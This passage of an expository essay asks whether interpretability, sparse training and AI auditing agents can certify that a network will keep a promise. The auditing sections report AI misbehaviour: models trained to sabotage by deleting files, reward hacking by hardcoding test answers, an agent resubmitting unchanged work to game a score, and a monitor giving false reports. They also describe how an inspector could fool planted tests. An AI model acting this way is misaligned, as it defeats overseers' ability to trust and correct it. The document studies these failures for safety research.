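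Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation. This is a mixed result for inspecting internals, because importance sampling works by finding examples of the failure. If nobody can find an input that makes the trustee break its promise, importance sampling has nothing to reweight. Activation extrapolation can give an estimate without any examples, but only by assuming that the extremes of the distribution follow the same pattern as its middle. A network that behaves differently in one unusual situation would violate that assumption. Neither approach is mechanistic by ARC's later standard.

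### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, opened a contest to improve on cumulant propagation. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random multilayer perceptron and estimates the average activations in its final layer within a fixed budget of operations. They may use any method, including sampling. The organisers wrote in ARC's announcement that they strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

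The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers, and its best entries appeared to build on ARC's own method. Phase 1 ran until the end of July and used networks with 32 hidden layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks from 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep to 1,024 wide and 16 deep, partly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Phase 2 offered $100,000 in prizes and closed to entries on 17 October 2026, with the winners due in November.

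*A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey that a participant compiled with a language model's help, describes what went wrong. In one team's measurements, ARC's version of cumulant propagation was 46 times better than sampling at 4 layers but only 1.3 times better at 32, where it was also unstable. Small errors in the estimated means passed from layer to layer without growing or shrinking, so errors from successive layers added up. Another team found that neurons near the point where ReLU switches them on tend to switch together, and that this tendency strengthens with depth. A method that treats each neuron separately can't represent this, so the presumption of independence fails even in untrained networks.

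Several teams still used quick estimates from the weights, either to decide which neurons needed samples or to subtract part of the random error from the samples. The survey covers only methods that entrants chose to publish, and the teams at the top of the leaderboard had published nothing. Random networks are also an imperfect test of ARC's larger hope, because they offer the least structure to exploit. Even so, an inspector who had to estimate a deep network's average behaviour in the summer of 2026 would have done better to rely mainly on sampling.

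### From a rare failure to a worst-case claim

A failure rate on one distribution is an average-case guarantee at best, and the investor may end up in a game that the distribution hardly covers. ARC's plan for going further is to search over distributions. Let M be the network, and let C be a detector that gives 1 if an output is a failure and 0 if it is not. For a distribution D, the failure rate is

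r(D) = E_{x∼D}[C(M(x))].

A search adjusts D to maximize this rate, while training adjusts the weights of M to minimize it.

If the search could consider every distribution, including those that always produce the same input, it would determine the worst case, because the highest failure rate would be 1 if the network failed on any input and 0 if it failed on none. For the toy trustee, a search that started with investments below 100 should move towards larger ones as soon as the estimator linked unit B to a lower repayment, even if no sample had yet contained a broken promise.

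The plan needs a very flexible family of distributions. ARC mentions a network that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. No tester could produce that input, but someone might eventually find the factors and give them to the network. The search would need to represent "inputs that contain the factors" without being able to generate one, and the estimator would need to predict the network's behaviour on them.

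Training a network to lower its estimated failure rate can remove failures, but it can also move them to places where the estimate is too low. The matching sampling principle limits the average error over contexts chosen at random, so it gives little assurance when an optimiser chooses the weights. The estimator would therefore have to stay accurate as training changes the weights, which ARC hopes to achieve by updating the explanation throughout.

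The plan also assumes a detector that can recognise failures. For failures that no simple formula can define, ARC suggests building the detector from several AI systems that investigate an output together. Such a detector might be too slow to check every output once the network is in use, and a network more capable than the detector might learn to fool it. The estimate would then accurately reflect how often the detector flags an output, but would leave out the failures it misses.

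ARC's proposed remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would explain why the detector normally approves the network's outputs, then flag any output the detector approves for a different reason. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 essay by an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity, says that nobody has managed to state this idea as a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while working on estimation.

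### Finding an explanation

Under the matching sampling principle, a good explanation exists, but it is useful only to someone who can find it. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, discussed this and other difficulties in a sequence of posts that ARC links to from its site. In its 2026 essay, ARC replies in part that the sequence predates most of the recent progress and that much of what is now central to the agenda doesn't appear in it.

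The main change is a stronger version of the principle that ARC calls "train and explain". According to this version, every training procedure has a corresponding explaining procedure that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The explaining procedure runs alongside training and records each piece of structure as it enters the weights. If it took exactly as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

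A strong reason to watch training instead of studying the finished network is that the weights may hide their structure. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it does on each input. If weights can hide their structure in the same way, no practical inspection of the weights alone will find it, though a record of training might still reveal it. The investor therefore needs more from the committer than the finished network.

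The reply may not fully meet the objection. The essay says that ARC has yet to find a non-trivial problem of this kind that it fully understands, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag". It also isn't clear what an explanation should look like. The best guess is some form of compression, such as a short program that would generate the weights. Real inputs add a further problem, since no formula describes what people will ask a language model. ARC proposes to learn about the inputs from samples, because natural inputs aren't designed to mislead, and to keep the mechanistic rule for the network. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, now the organisation's executive director, describes the programme as an ambitious bet.

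### Cherry-picked arguments

A heuristic estimate changes with every argument the estimator receives. If the committer is the one who finds an explanation, they can steer the estimate by choosing which arguments to present, without saying anything false.

In the previous section's example, the network's right answer leads by 3, and 100 unexplained parts can each raise or lower the lead by 0.1. Suppose 50 of them raise it and 50 lower it, so the true lead is still 3. The heuristic estimate is also 3 by default, because the parts should roughly cancel. If a committer then shows that 50 particular parts each raise the lead, and says nothing about the rest, the estimate rises to 3 + 5 = 8, even though every statement is true. Such selective reporting can't inflate the result of a compact proof, which must allow for the other 50 parts all lowering the lead and therefore gives 3 + 5 − 5 = 3.

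A committer who knows that the three rare conditions always occur together can make the estimate far too low by withholding that fact. If the committer presents only the three separate rates of 10⁻⁶, the estimator presumes independence and multiplies them, which gives 10⁻¹⁸ when the true probability of all three occurring is 10⁻⁶.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu treated this as a central difficulty, and their main open problem was whether any procedure could accept the intuitively valid uses of the presumption of independence while rejecting spurious ones. ARC has since listed cherry-picking among its unsolved problems. In the example of the 100 parts, letting an opponent present counterarguments would help if the opponent can find the other 50. It would help less with a correlation that only the committer knows about. Surprise accounting may catch some cases, since 50 checks that all come out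 in the committer's favour would add about 50 bits to the surprise of the explanation.

ARC does not require its estimator to verify the explanation, because it believes checking would multiply the time allowed by roughly the number of weights. That would be a factor of several thousand even for the 8,320-weight networks in the largest-of-four task, and billions for a language model. ARC relies instead on the explaining procedure, which has to be accurate on average over the random choices made in training. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether its own network is safe, because the developer runs both procedures and does not want to deceive itself.

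A committer could mislead an investor by training 1,000 trustees, calculating an estimate for each, and offering the one whose estimate is most flattering compared with how it really behaves. Even if the estimates were accurate on average, the one for the chosen trustee could be badly wrong. ARC's explaining procedure could allow for this if it were given a record of the selection as well as the training. The investor or someone trustworthy would therefore need to run the procedure with a complete record, including the 999 discarded networks.

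## Training networks to be easier to read

A committer can make a network easier to inspect by training it differently, but the resulting network usually costs more to train or performs worse. Accepting these drawbacks may give the investor some evidence that the committer intends to keep its promise, because a committer who means to break the promise may not think they are worth it. Economists call this a costly signal.

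### When the cost separates honest from dishonest committers

In the trust game, an honest committer returns 15 of the 30 and keeps 15, while a dishonest one keeps all 30. Suppose the investor entrusts money only to a readable network that has passed inspection. Training such a network costs c, an honest network always passes, and inspection catches a planned breach with probability d. The expected profits are

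honest committer: 15 − c

dishonest committer: 30(1 − d) − c

so only the honest committer pays when 30(1 − d) < c < 15.

| Chance that inspection catches a breach | Both pay if c is | Only the honest pay if c is | Only the dishonest pay if c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 15 | – | 15 to 30 |
| 0.5 | below 15 | – | – |
| 0.8 | below 6 | 6 to 15 | – |
| 0.95 | below 1.5 | 1.5 to 15 | – |

The cost alone does not help the investor identify honest committers. A dishonest committer, who plans to keep 30, gains more from the investor's trust than an honest one, who plans to keep 15, so without a good inspection a high cost drives away honest committers first. If both pay, passing the inspection is still evidence of honesty. When half of all committers are honest and d is 0.8, a network that passes has a 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%, chance of being honest. That is enough for the investor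 who needs a probability of 2/3, but not for one who needs 0.95.

The extra cost of a readable network deters dishonest committers only if they pay it before the inspection. If the network is instead expensive to run, a dishonest committer whose network fails inspection never pays the running cost and so loses nothing by trying. Lost capability doesn't deter them either, for the same reason, and it makes the investor harder to satisfy. If a less capable trustee turns 10 into 10m and returns half, the investor gains 5m − 10, and the threshold becomes 10/(5m) = 2/m. The threshold is the familiar 2/3 when m = 3 and rises to 0.8 when m = 2.5. When m = 2, the investor has nothing to gain.

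A committer can also spread the training cost over many games. A cost of 100 is too much for one game, but an honest committer who expects 20 games earns 300. A committer who plans to cheat in the first game wouldn't pay it, but one who plans to keep the promise 19 times and cheat in the last game might, because that would earn 315.

### Weight-sparse transformers

The most thorough attempt at a readable language model is OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and lowered the number over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

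They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted text equally well.

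The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. Including connections outside the circuit, these components have only 41, so the researchers hope that someone could understand such a circuit from the weights alone, without choosing a task first. That would help certify a network's future choices. In the toy trustee, for example, unit B is never active for investments up to 100, but anyone who lists the nonzero weights leading to the output will find it.

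More complicated behaviour was harder to read this way. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. The minimal circuit has four connections, but its components have about 1,500 in total. Understanding the circuit still let the researchers predict failures. Because the circuit takes an average, a long list should dilute the signal, and the full model did get long nested lists wrong. It also made errors when an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket. Dilution caused errors in dense models of similar ability too.

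The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Part of this is due to inefficient training, which could improve. But chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks, so Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. Making the models wider improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field from November, still describes scaling past that size as a challenge. Under Leo Gao's online announcement of the work (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind important decisions, which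 presumably involve far more than a few neurons. A promise to an investor may depend on such goals and principles.

### Whether the readable circuits are the real ones

A small circuit found in a sparse network can still misrepresent how the network works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments on children's stories and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then ran the circuit search on an absurd task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, which ends in "he" or "she". If the search can assemble a circuit for a task the model never learned, finding a circuit is weak evidence that the model uses it.

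Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori ran the search only on sentences whose two names had different genders. In those sentences, a circuit can predict the pronoun equally well by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. When both names have the same gender, the opposite rule always fails. The full model was right on 81% of these same-gender sentences, but many of the circuits scored close to zero, so the search had found the wrong rule even though the model mostly followed the right one. Runs that differed only in their random starting point also produced circuits that behaved quite differently on the same-gender sentences.

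Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Drori also set everything outside the circuit to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and this may be part of the problem. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages may have been more faithful, although using them gave circuits of around 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests, which replace the supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts.

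An inspector could avoid the search by trying to understand every weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights from Gao and colleagues' model and recorded which tokens the removal affected. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters. To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied:

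recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

For one weight, the rule was that the token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight at only those tokens undid all the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid none. Restoring a weight where its rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, restoring it elsewhere could undo at most 25%, and both had to hold on new text.

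By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled had a reliable rule, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights still lack a reliable rule. The rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim didn't test them on a different kind of text. Like the masking tests on SAE features, the method can miss a weight that matters only in rare situations.

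### Few active neurons

A less demanding kind of sparsity limits how many neurons are active at once without restricting the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer, at most eight of which can be active on any token. To measure readability, they had a language model label neurons and predict from each label whether the neuron would be active on new examples. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 60.5% for those of a dense model that predicts text equally well, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

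Circuits for single predictions were small too. Of 15 prompts, 14 had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that gave the right word at least 95% of its normal probability. The median circuit had 12 neurons. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to produce "eat". But removing those 11 from the model still left "eat" with a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons were contributing.

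The trade-off appears modest. Across 35 models, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required layers about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. But these models are very small, and the method constrains only the blocks of neurons, so an inspector still has to work out what the attention heads do.

### Layers that an inspector can read with algebra

In most networks, the hardest step to analyse is the function that switches neurons on and off, such as ReLU. A bilinear layer does without it. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gives the formula

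g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where x is the list of inputs, W and V are matrices of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying the two resulting lists entry by entry. Each output is therefore a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which a symmetric matrix B can represent:

output = xᵀBx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector q is a direction in the input, and its eigenvalue λ determines how strongly that direction raises or lowers the output. For example, if a neuron multiplies the inputs a and b, its output is ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)², which is positive when a and b have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

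In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues found that a few interpretable directions accounted for much of the structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They report that bilinear layers perform competitively with ordinary ones, so a committer would lose much less performance than with sparse weights. The analysis needs only the network's weights, whereas an SAE describes a finished network's activations on a particular dataset.

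Bilinear layers also limit how a network can behave on untested inputs. If a trustee consists of one such layer that receives the sum x and a constant, the repayment must have the form a + bx + cx². If it returns exactly half for three different sums, it must do so for every sum, because no such formula can follow one rule up to 300 and another above it. This guarantee weakens quickly as layers are stacked. Each layer can double the highest power of x, so ten layers can produce a formula with powers up to 1,024, which can change sharply outside the tested range. Attention heads usually don't have this algebraic form. An inspector who keeps only the directions with large eigenvalues can also miss how the network responds to an unusual input that points along one of the others.

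### Confining a capability to one part of the network

A designer worried about one kind of behaviour could try to confine it to a known part of the network. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to block some of these changes, so that examples of a chosen kind change only a chosen part of the network. The designer can then study that part, switch it off or delete it.

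In one experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructed the images. The researchers trained it to encode the digits 0–4 in one half of those numbers and 5–9 in the other. They then trained separate decoders, which they called certificates, to reconstruct every digit from only one half. The decoder for the second half could draw 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. The decoder works like a probe, so its failure makes it less likely that the second half contains hidden information about 0–4 but doesn't rule it out.

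In the experiment closest to the trust game, an agent learned to walk to two kinds of square, Diamond and Ghost. The researchers routed the two behaviours to different modules, and removing the Ghost module steered the agent towards Diamond. This worked even when only 1% of the training data was labelled. They attribute this to absorption, in which a part of the network that has begun to specialise also learns from related unlabelled examples.

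The largest model they trained this way had 0.7 billion weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method, confining biology knowledge to a small part of a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia and then deleting that part. General training was only 6% slower. Shilov and colleagues then tried to reteach the model biology to see whether the knowledge was gone. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model treated with an existing method of making finished models forget needed 13 million. In separate tests on models of 8 to 64 million weights, less of the confined knowledge leaked into the rest of the network in larger models.

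A trustee's designer might use this to route every example of a broken promise to one module and then delete that module. The inspector would know where the network learned a labelled behaviour but not how the rest of the network decides. The method also depends on having examples of the behaviour. If training never included an investment above 100, there is no breach to route, and unit B remains in the network.

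### Deciding through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, one network turns the input into a list of concepts that a person has named, and a second stage makes the decision from those concepts alone. If a trustee had to decide from "a promise is in force", "the sum is large" and "the investor is new", each either true or false, an inspector could check all eight combinations, which would give the decision stage a worst-case guarantee. A computer could still check the combinations of 30 concepts, which number about a billion.

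In practice, the stages usually exchange scores instead of true-or-false values, and a score can carry information beyond its concept. A trustee could score "a promise is in force" at 0.93 for small investments and 0.91 for large ones. An inspector would read both as yes, but the decision stage can treat them differently. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this is a flaw in the basic design, because training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding anything else.

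*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures such leakage by comparing the model's accuracy with the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

If the true concepts allow at most 90% accuracy and the model reaches 95%, some of its information must come from elsewhere. A difference of zero doesn't prove that nothing leaks, because mistakes in naming the concepts can cancel the accuracy gained from a leak. The difference can also fail to reveal a rare leak because it is an average.

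Rounding every score to true or false removes most of the leakage but can lower accuracy, since a short list of concepts rarely contains everything relevant. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when the list is incomplete, and that people can still correct the model's concepts if the design keeps information about each concept separate. This defence is reasonable for a doctor who wants an accurate model and the ability to overrule it. It doesn't help an investor much, because the trustee may use the leaked information to decide when to break its promise.

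*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the fixed list with ordinary language. An existing model describes an image in several captions, and a separate classifier receives only the text. The captioning model stays unchanged while the classifier trains, so the two can't develop a private code during that training. But nobody can list every possible caption, so the complete check that made a short list of concepts attractive is no longer possible. In both designs, the network that names the concepts is still uninterpreted. If it wrongly reports that no promise is in force whenever the investment is 200, the decision stage will keep the money even if it works correctly.

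### Readable copies of dense models

Because readable networks take a lot of compute to train, researchers have also tried to make readable copies of existing dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every stage. They then changed an activation that represented the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change back to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the quotation with the other mark. A similar experiment with a different activation had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

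Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, build the copy directly from the weights. They replace a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse ones, A and B, chosen to minimise the average error on recorded activations h:

average of ‖hW − hAB‖².

They replaced all 48 of the main weight matrices in GPT-2 small. The small errors in each matrix built up, and the copy's loss was 3.90. After further training it fell to 3.44, about the same as the loss of a sparse model trained from scratch on over 100 times as much text. In Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion weights, they replaced a single matrix.

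The further training rewarded the copy for predicting text, not for agreeing with GPT-2, so the two may still make different choices in particular cases. The choice of activations also matters. When Yan and colleagues ignored the activations and made AB as close to W as possible, the error in one heavily sparsified matrix was 37% of the matrix's size, compared with 42% for the usual method. The usual method still preserved the model's behaviour better on ordinary text, because its errors mainly affect activations that ordinary text rarely produces, though an unusual game might produce them.

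Suppose an inspector proves that the copy breaks its promise at a rate of at most r on some distribution, and that the copy and the original choose differently at a rate of at most δ. The original can then break its promise at a rate of up to

r + δ.

Even if the copy never fails, the inspector can certify only that the original's failure rate is at most δ. If the inspector estimates δ by running both networks, the rule of three applies to disagreements as it does to breaches. Testing the original alone would give the same bound with as many runs, so using the copy doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. The inspector can still use the copy to choose which games to try, as with the bracket circuit. To improve on testing, the inspector would have to use the weights to prove a limit on how often the two networks disagree. With an error of 37% in one matrix, that limit is unlikely to be useful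 once errors accumulate across 48 matrices.

The same difficulty arises if the readable network is trained first. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense version of their sparse blocks of neurons, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. A committer who published the sparse network but ran the dense one would still have to show that the two networks agree.

The committer can avoid the question by running the readable network in the game. This is more practical if the readable network only decides whether to repay and a larger, unread network handles the investments. The promise then also depends on the larger network giving the readable one accurate information and having no other way to move the money.

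## AI systems as inspectors, and who checks them

Even a network trained to be readable would take a person a long time to read. Someone who examined one weight a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 80 years to get through ten million weights, and large language models have thousands of times as many. An inspector of such a model needs AI systems to do most of the reading, and an investor who relies on the result has to decide whether to trust their findings.

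OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) describes how GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what activates each neuron, then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation alone. Each explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones, as *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) defines it. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar text, because it describes a correlation and leaves out the mechanism.

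GPT-4's explanations scored higher when it thought of possible counterexamples and revised the explanations in light of the neuron's activations. MAIA, an agent from 2024, made experiments routine. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), it designs and runs several rounds of them before settling on a description, which costs much more per concept than labelling in a single pass. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports spending about $65 on MAIA's descriptions of 100 neurons in one image model and $116 on 100 in another, including retries on neurons where the first attempt produced nothing. At those rates, describing as many neurons as GPT-2 XL has would cost roughly $200,000 to $360,000. That is too much for Alice, who has $100,000 at stake, but many investors who use the same trustee could share the bill.

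### One inspection, step by step

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that explains the components of a known circuit one at a time. It starts with 20 prompts for the task and some initial measurements, then repeats a cycle:

1. The agent reads the results of the previous experiments.
2. It writes down three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
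3. It chooses the next experiments and gives a reason for each.
4. A separate program runs the experiments and returns the results.

The agent can use the logit lens, activation patching and a display of which tokens an attention head attends to. When it has no more experiments to propose, it reports what the component does and summarises the evidence. On average, it took 4.5 cycles and 14.2 tool calls per component.

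In the indirect-object task, the agent started from sentences such as one where John gives Mary a drink. To test whether a head responds only to giving, it wrote "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". To test whether the head responds only to sentences about people, it wrote one about a company sending a proposal to a client.

If the initial measurements of the toy trustee cover only investments up to 100, a model that labels existing results would call unit B inactive. An agent that can choose new inputs could hypothesize that B responds to large sums, try an investment of 200, and ablate B to confirm that it blocks the repayment. But it would find this only if its hypotheses included large sums.

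Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with published ones for six circuit analyses, using GPT-5 as the judge. The agent did about as well as a simpler system in which Claude read a fixed set of results once. But the comparison was unreliable because Claude could recite the indirect-object circuit, including the location of individual heads, without running any experiments, and GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing it. When the researchers mixed scrambled results into the real ones, accuracy fell substantially only once the scrambled share exceeded 70%. So the agent did use its experiments, but its score on a famous circuit is a poor guide to its performance on a model nobody has studied.

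Some of the published answers were doubtful too. Earlier researchers had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

### How often auditing agents succeed

An auditing agent has the broader task of finding out what is wrong with a whole model. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described one such agent, which used chat, interpretability tools and a search through training data. It played the auditing game that three of four human teams had won, in which the model has a hidden reward-hacking objective. Single runs succeeded 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

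If the runs had been independent, just four would have given a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴). Either the runs tended to fail together, or the other agent lost correct findings when it combined them. Anthropic had also used the same game to develop the agent, so the results may overstate its ability.

A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers had named, and 88% of its attempts distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the transcripts.

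AuditBench gives a broader picture. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator and ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools. These are some of its average success rates:

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and generated user messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
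| Chat and summaries from Petri, an agent that holds test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools don't read the network's internals at all. Steering, which does, made the investigator worse.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting files, but did not train them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. A researcher using Petri correctly classified all five within two hours. Petri's own scores and summary report exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

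Petri had collected the evidence against the other two. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the sabotage no longer stood out when Petri combined about 2,100 conversations, many of which showed milder faults. If 20 conversations out of 2,000 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 3, the average is only 3.07. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An investor who worries about a rare breach should therefore ask for an inspector's worst findings as well as its averages.

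Agents do better when someone has already identified the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. For every fault, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. But the researchers had chosen the faults and supplied tests for them. They acknowledge that the agents would have no score to improve if a fault were unknown or rare. The trustee's investor faces that harder problem, because nobody has said which games to worry about.

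### Why good evidence may not help

A tool can reveal a planted behaviour when researchers test the tool on its own, yet fail to help an agent find that behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their records of the investigations suggest several causes.

The agent often barely used the tool it was given. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried it. When the agent could choose the opening words of the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have produced anyway. Tools that had a helper model write varied prompts did best because they solved much of this problem.

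Other tools misled the agent. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating the confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised.

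An inspecting agent can have relevant evidence and still miss the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Its SAE features referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked the model general questions about puzzles and code. SAE features were more useful with a second model, which was biased against AI regulation, because they referred to regulation and the criticism of governments. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with the SAE features, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

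As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reported that activation oracles had not given interpretability agents clear gains in practice. More capable investigators may use such tools better. A certificate that lists an agent's tools is therefore weak evidence unless someone has measured how that agent performs with them.

### The inspector is another network

Suppose an AI inspector reports that a trustee will keep its promise. The inspector's own choices, including what it reports, come from weights that the investor can't read either. A second AI system could inspect the first, but it would need an inspector too.

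The doubt about the inspector limits what its report is worth. Let m be its miss rate when it works as it did in tests, and t the probability that it does so in the real case. If it otherwise passes every trustee, its true miss rate is

tm + (1 − t).

With m = 1% and t = 95%, this is about 6%. In the earlier example where one trustee in ten has a hidden tendency, the chance that a passing trustee has one rises from about 1 in 900 to about 1 in 150. Improving the inspector's tools lowers m but doesn't change t, so the 6% can't fall below 5%.

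The inspector and the trustee may have learned the same mistake, which is one reason t could fall short. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models to judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same developer, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. If the inspector and the trustee misread "a fair share" in the same way, the inspector will approve a repayment that the investor considers a breach.

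The inspector may also have interests of its own. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, and Treutlein and colleagues ran their audit partly because a model in that position could undermine the work. One of their benign models gave a clearly false report when tested as a monitor. An inspector could also produce a misleading certificate simply by repeating a test until the trustee passed. Chen and colleagues' monitor detected similar behavior in an agent. It flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.

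The investor could ignore how the inspector works and rely on its record with planted cases. AI inspectors suit this approach because, as Anthropic points out, they can repeat the same audit from scratch many times. But the record applies to real trustees only if the inspector can't tell them from planted ones. If it can, an inspector that wanted to pass a particular trustee could catch every planted case and still pass that trustee. The investor inspected the trustee's weights because its past behaviour might not predict its future behaviour, and the inspector's record might not predict its future behaviour either.

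### Reports that a simple program can check

Some reports don't require trust in their author. If the inspector says that the toy trustee returns nothing for an investment of 200, the investor can run the network once to check, so a dishonest inspector can't fake such a counterexample. A short program can also check a compact proof of the trustee's failure rate, whoever supplied the explanation behind it, and can repeat the experiments listed in a report to confirm the results.

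A counterexample refutes a worst-case guarantee, and a checked proof can establish one, though so far only for small networks. In both cases the investor still has to trust the checking program, the rule that defines a breach, and the claim that the inspected weights are the ones in use. Deciding whether a language model's answer breaks a promise may require another model, whose judgement would also need to be checked.

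Investors most often want a report that the inspector searched thoroughly and found nothing. A program can confirm that the inspector ran the listed experiments, but not that they were the right ones or that the inspector reported everything it noticed.

### Predictions scored by intervention

An explanation that nobody can prove may still yield predictions. The inspector can state in advance what changing part of the network will do, and a program can make the change and compare the result with the prediction.

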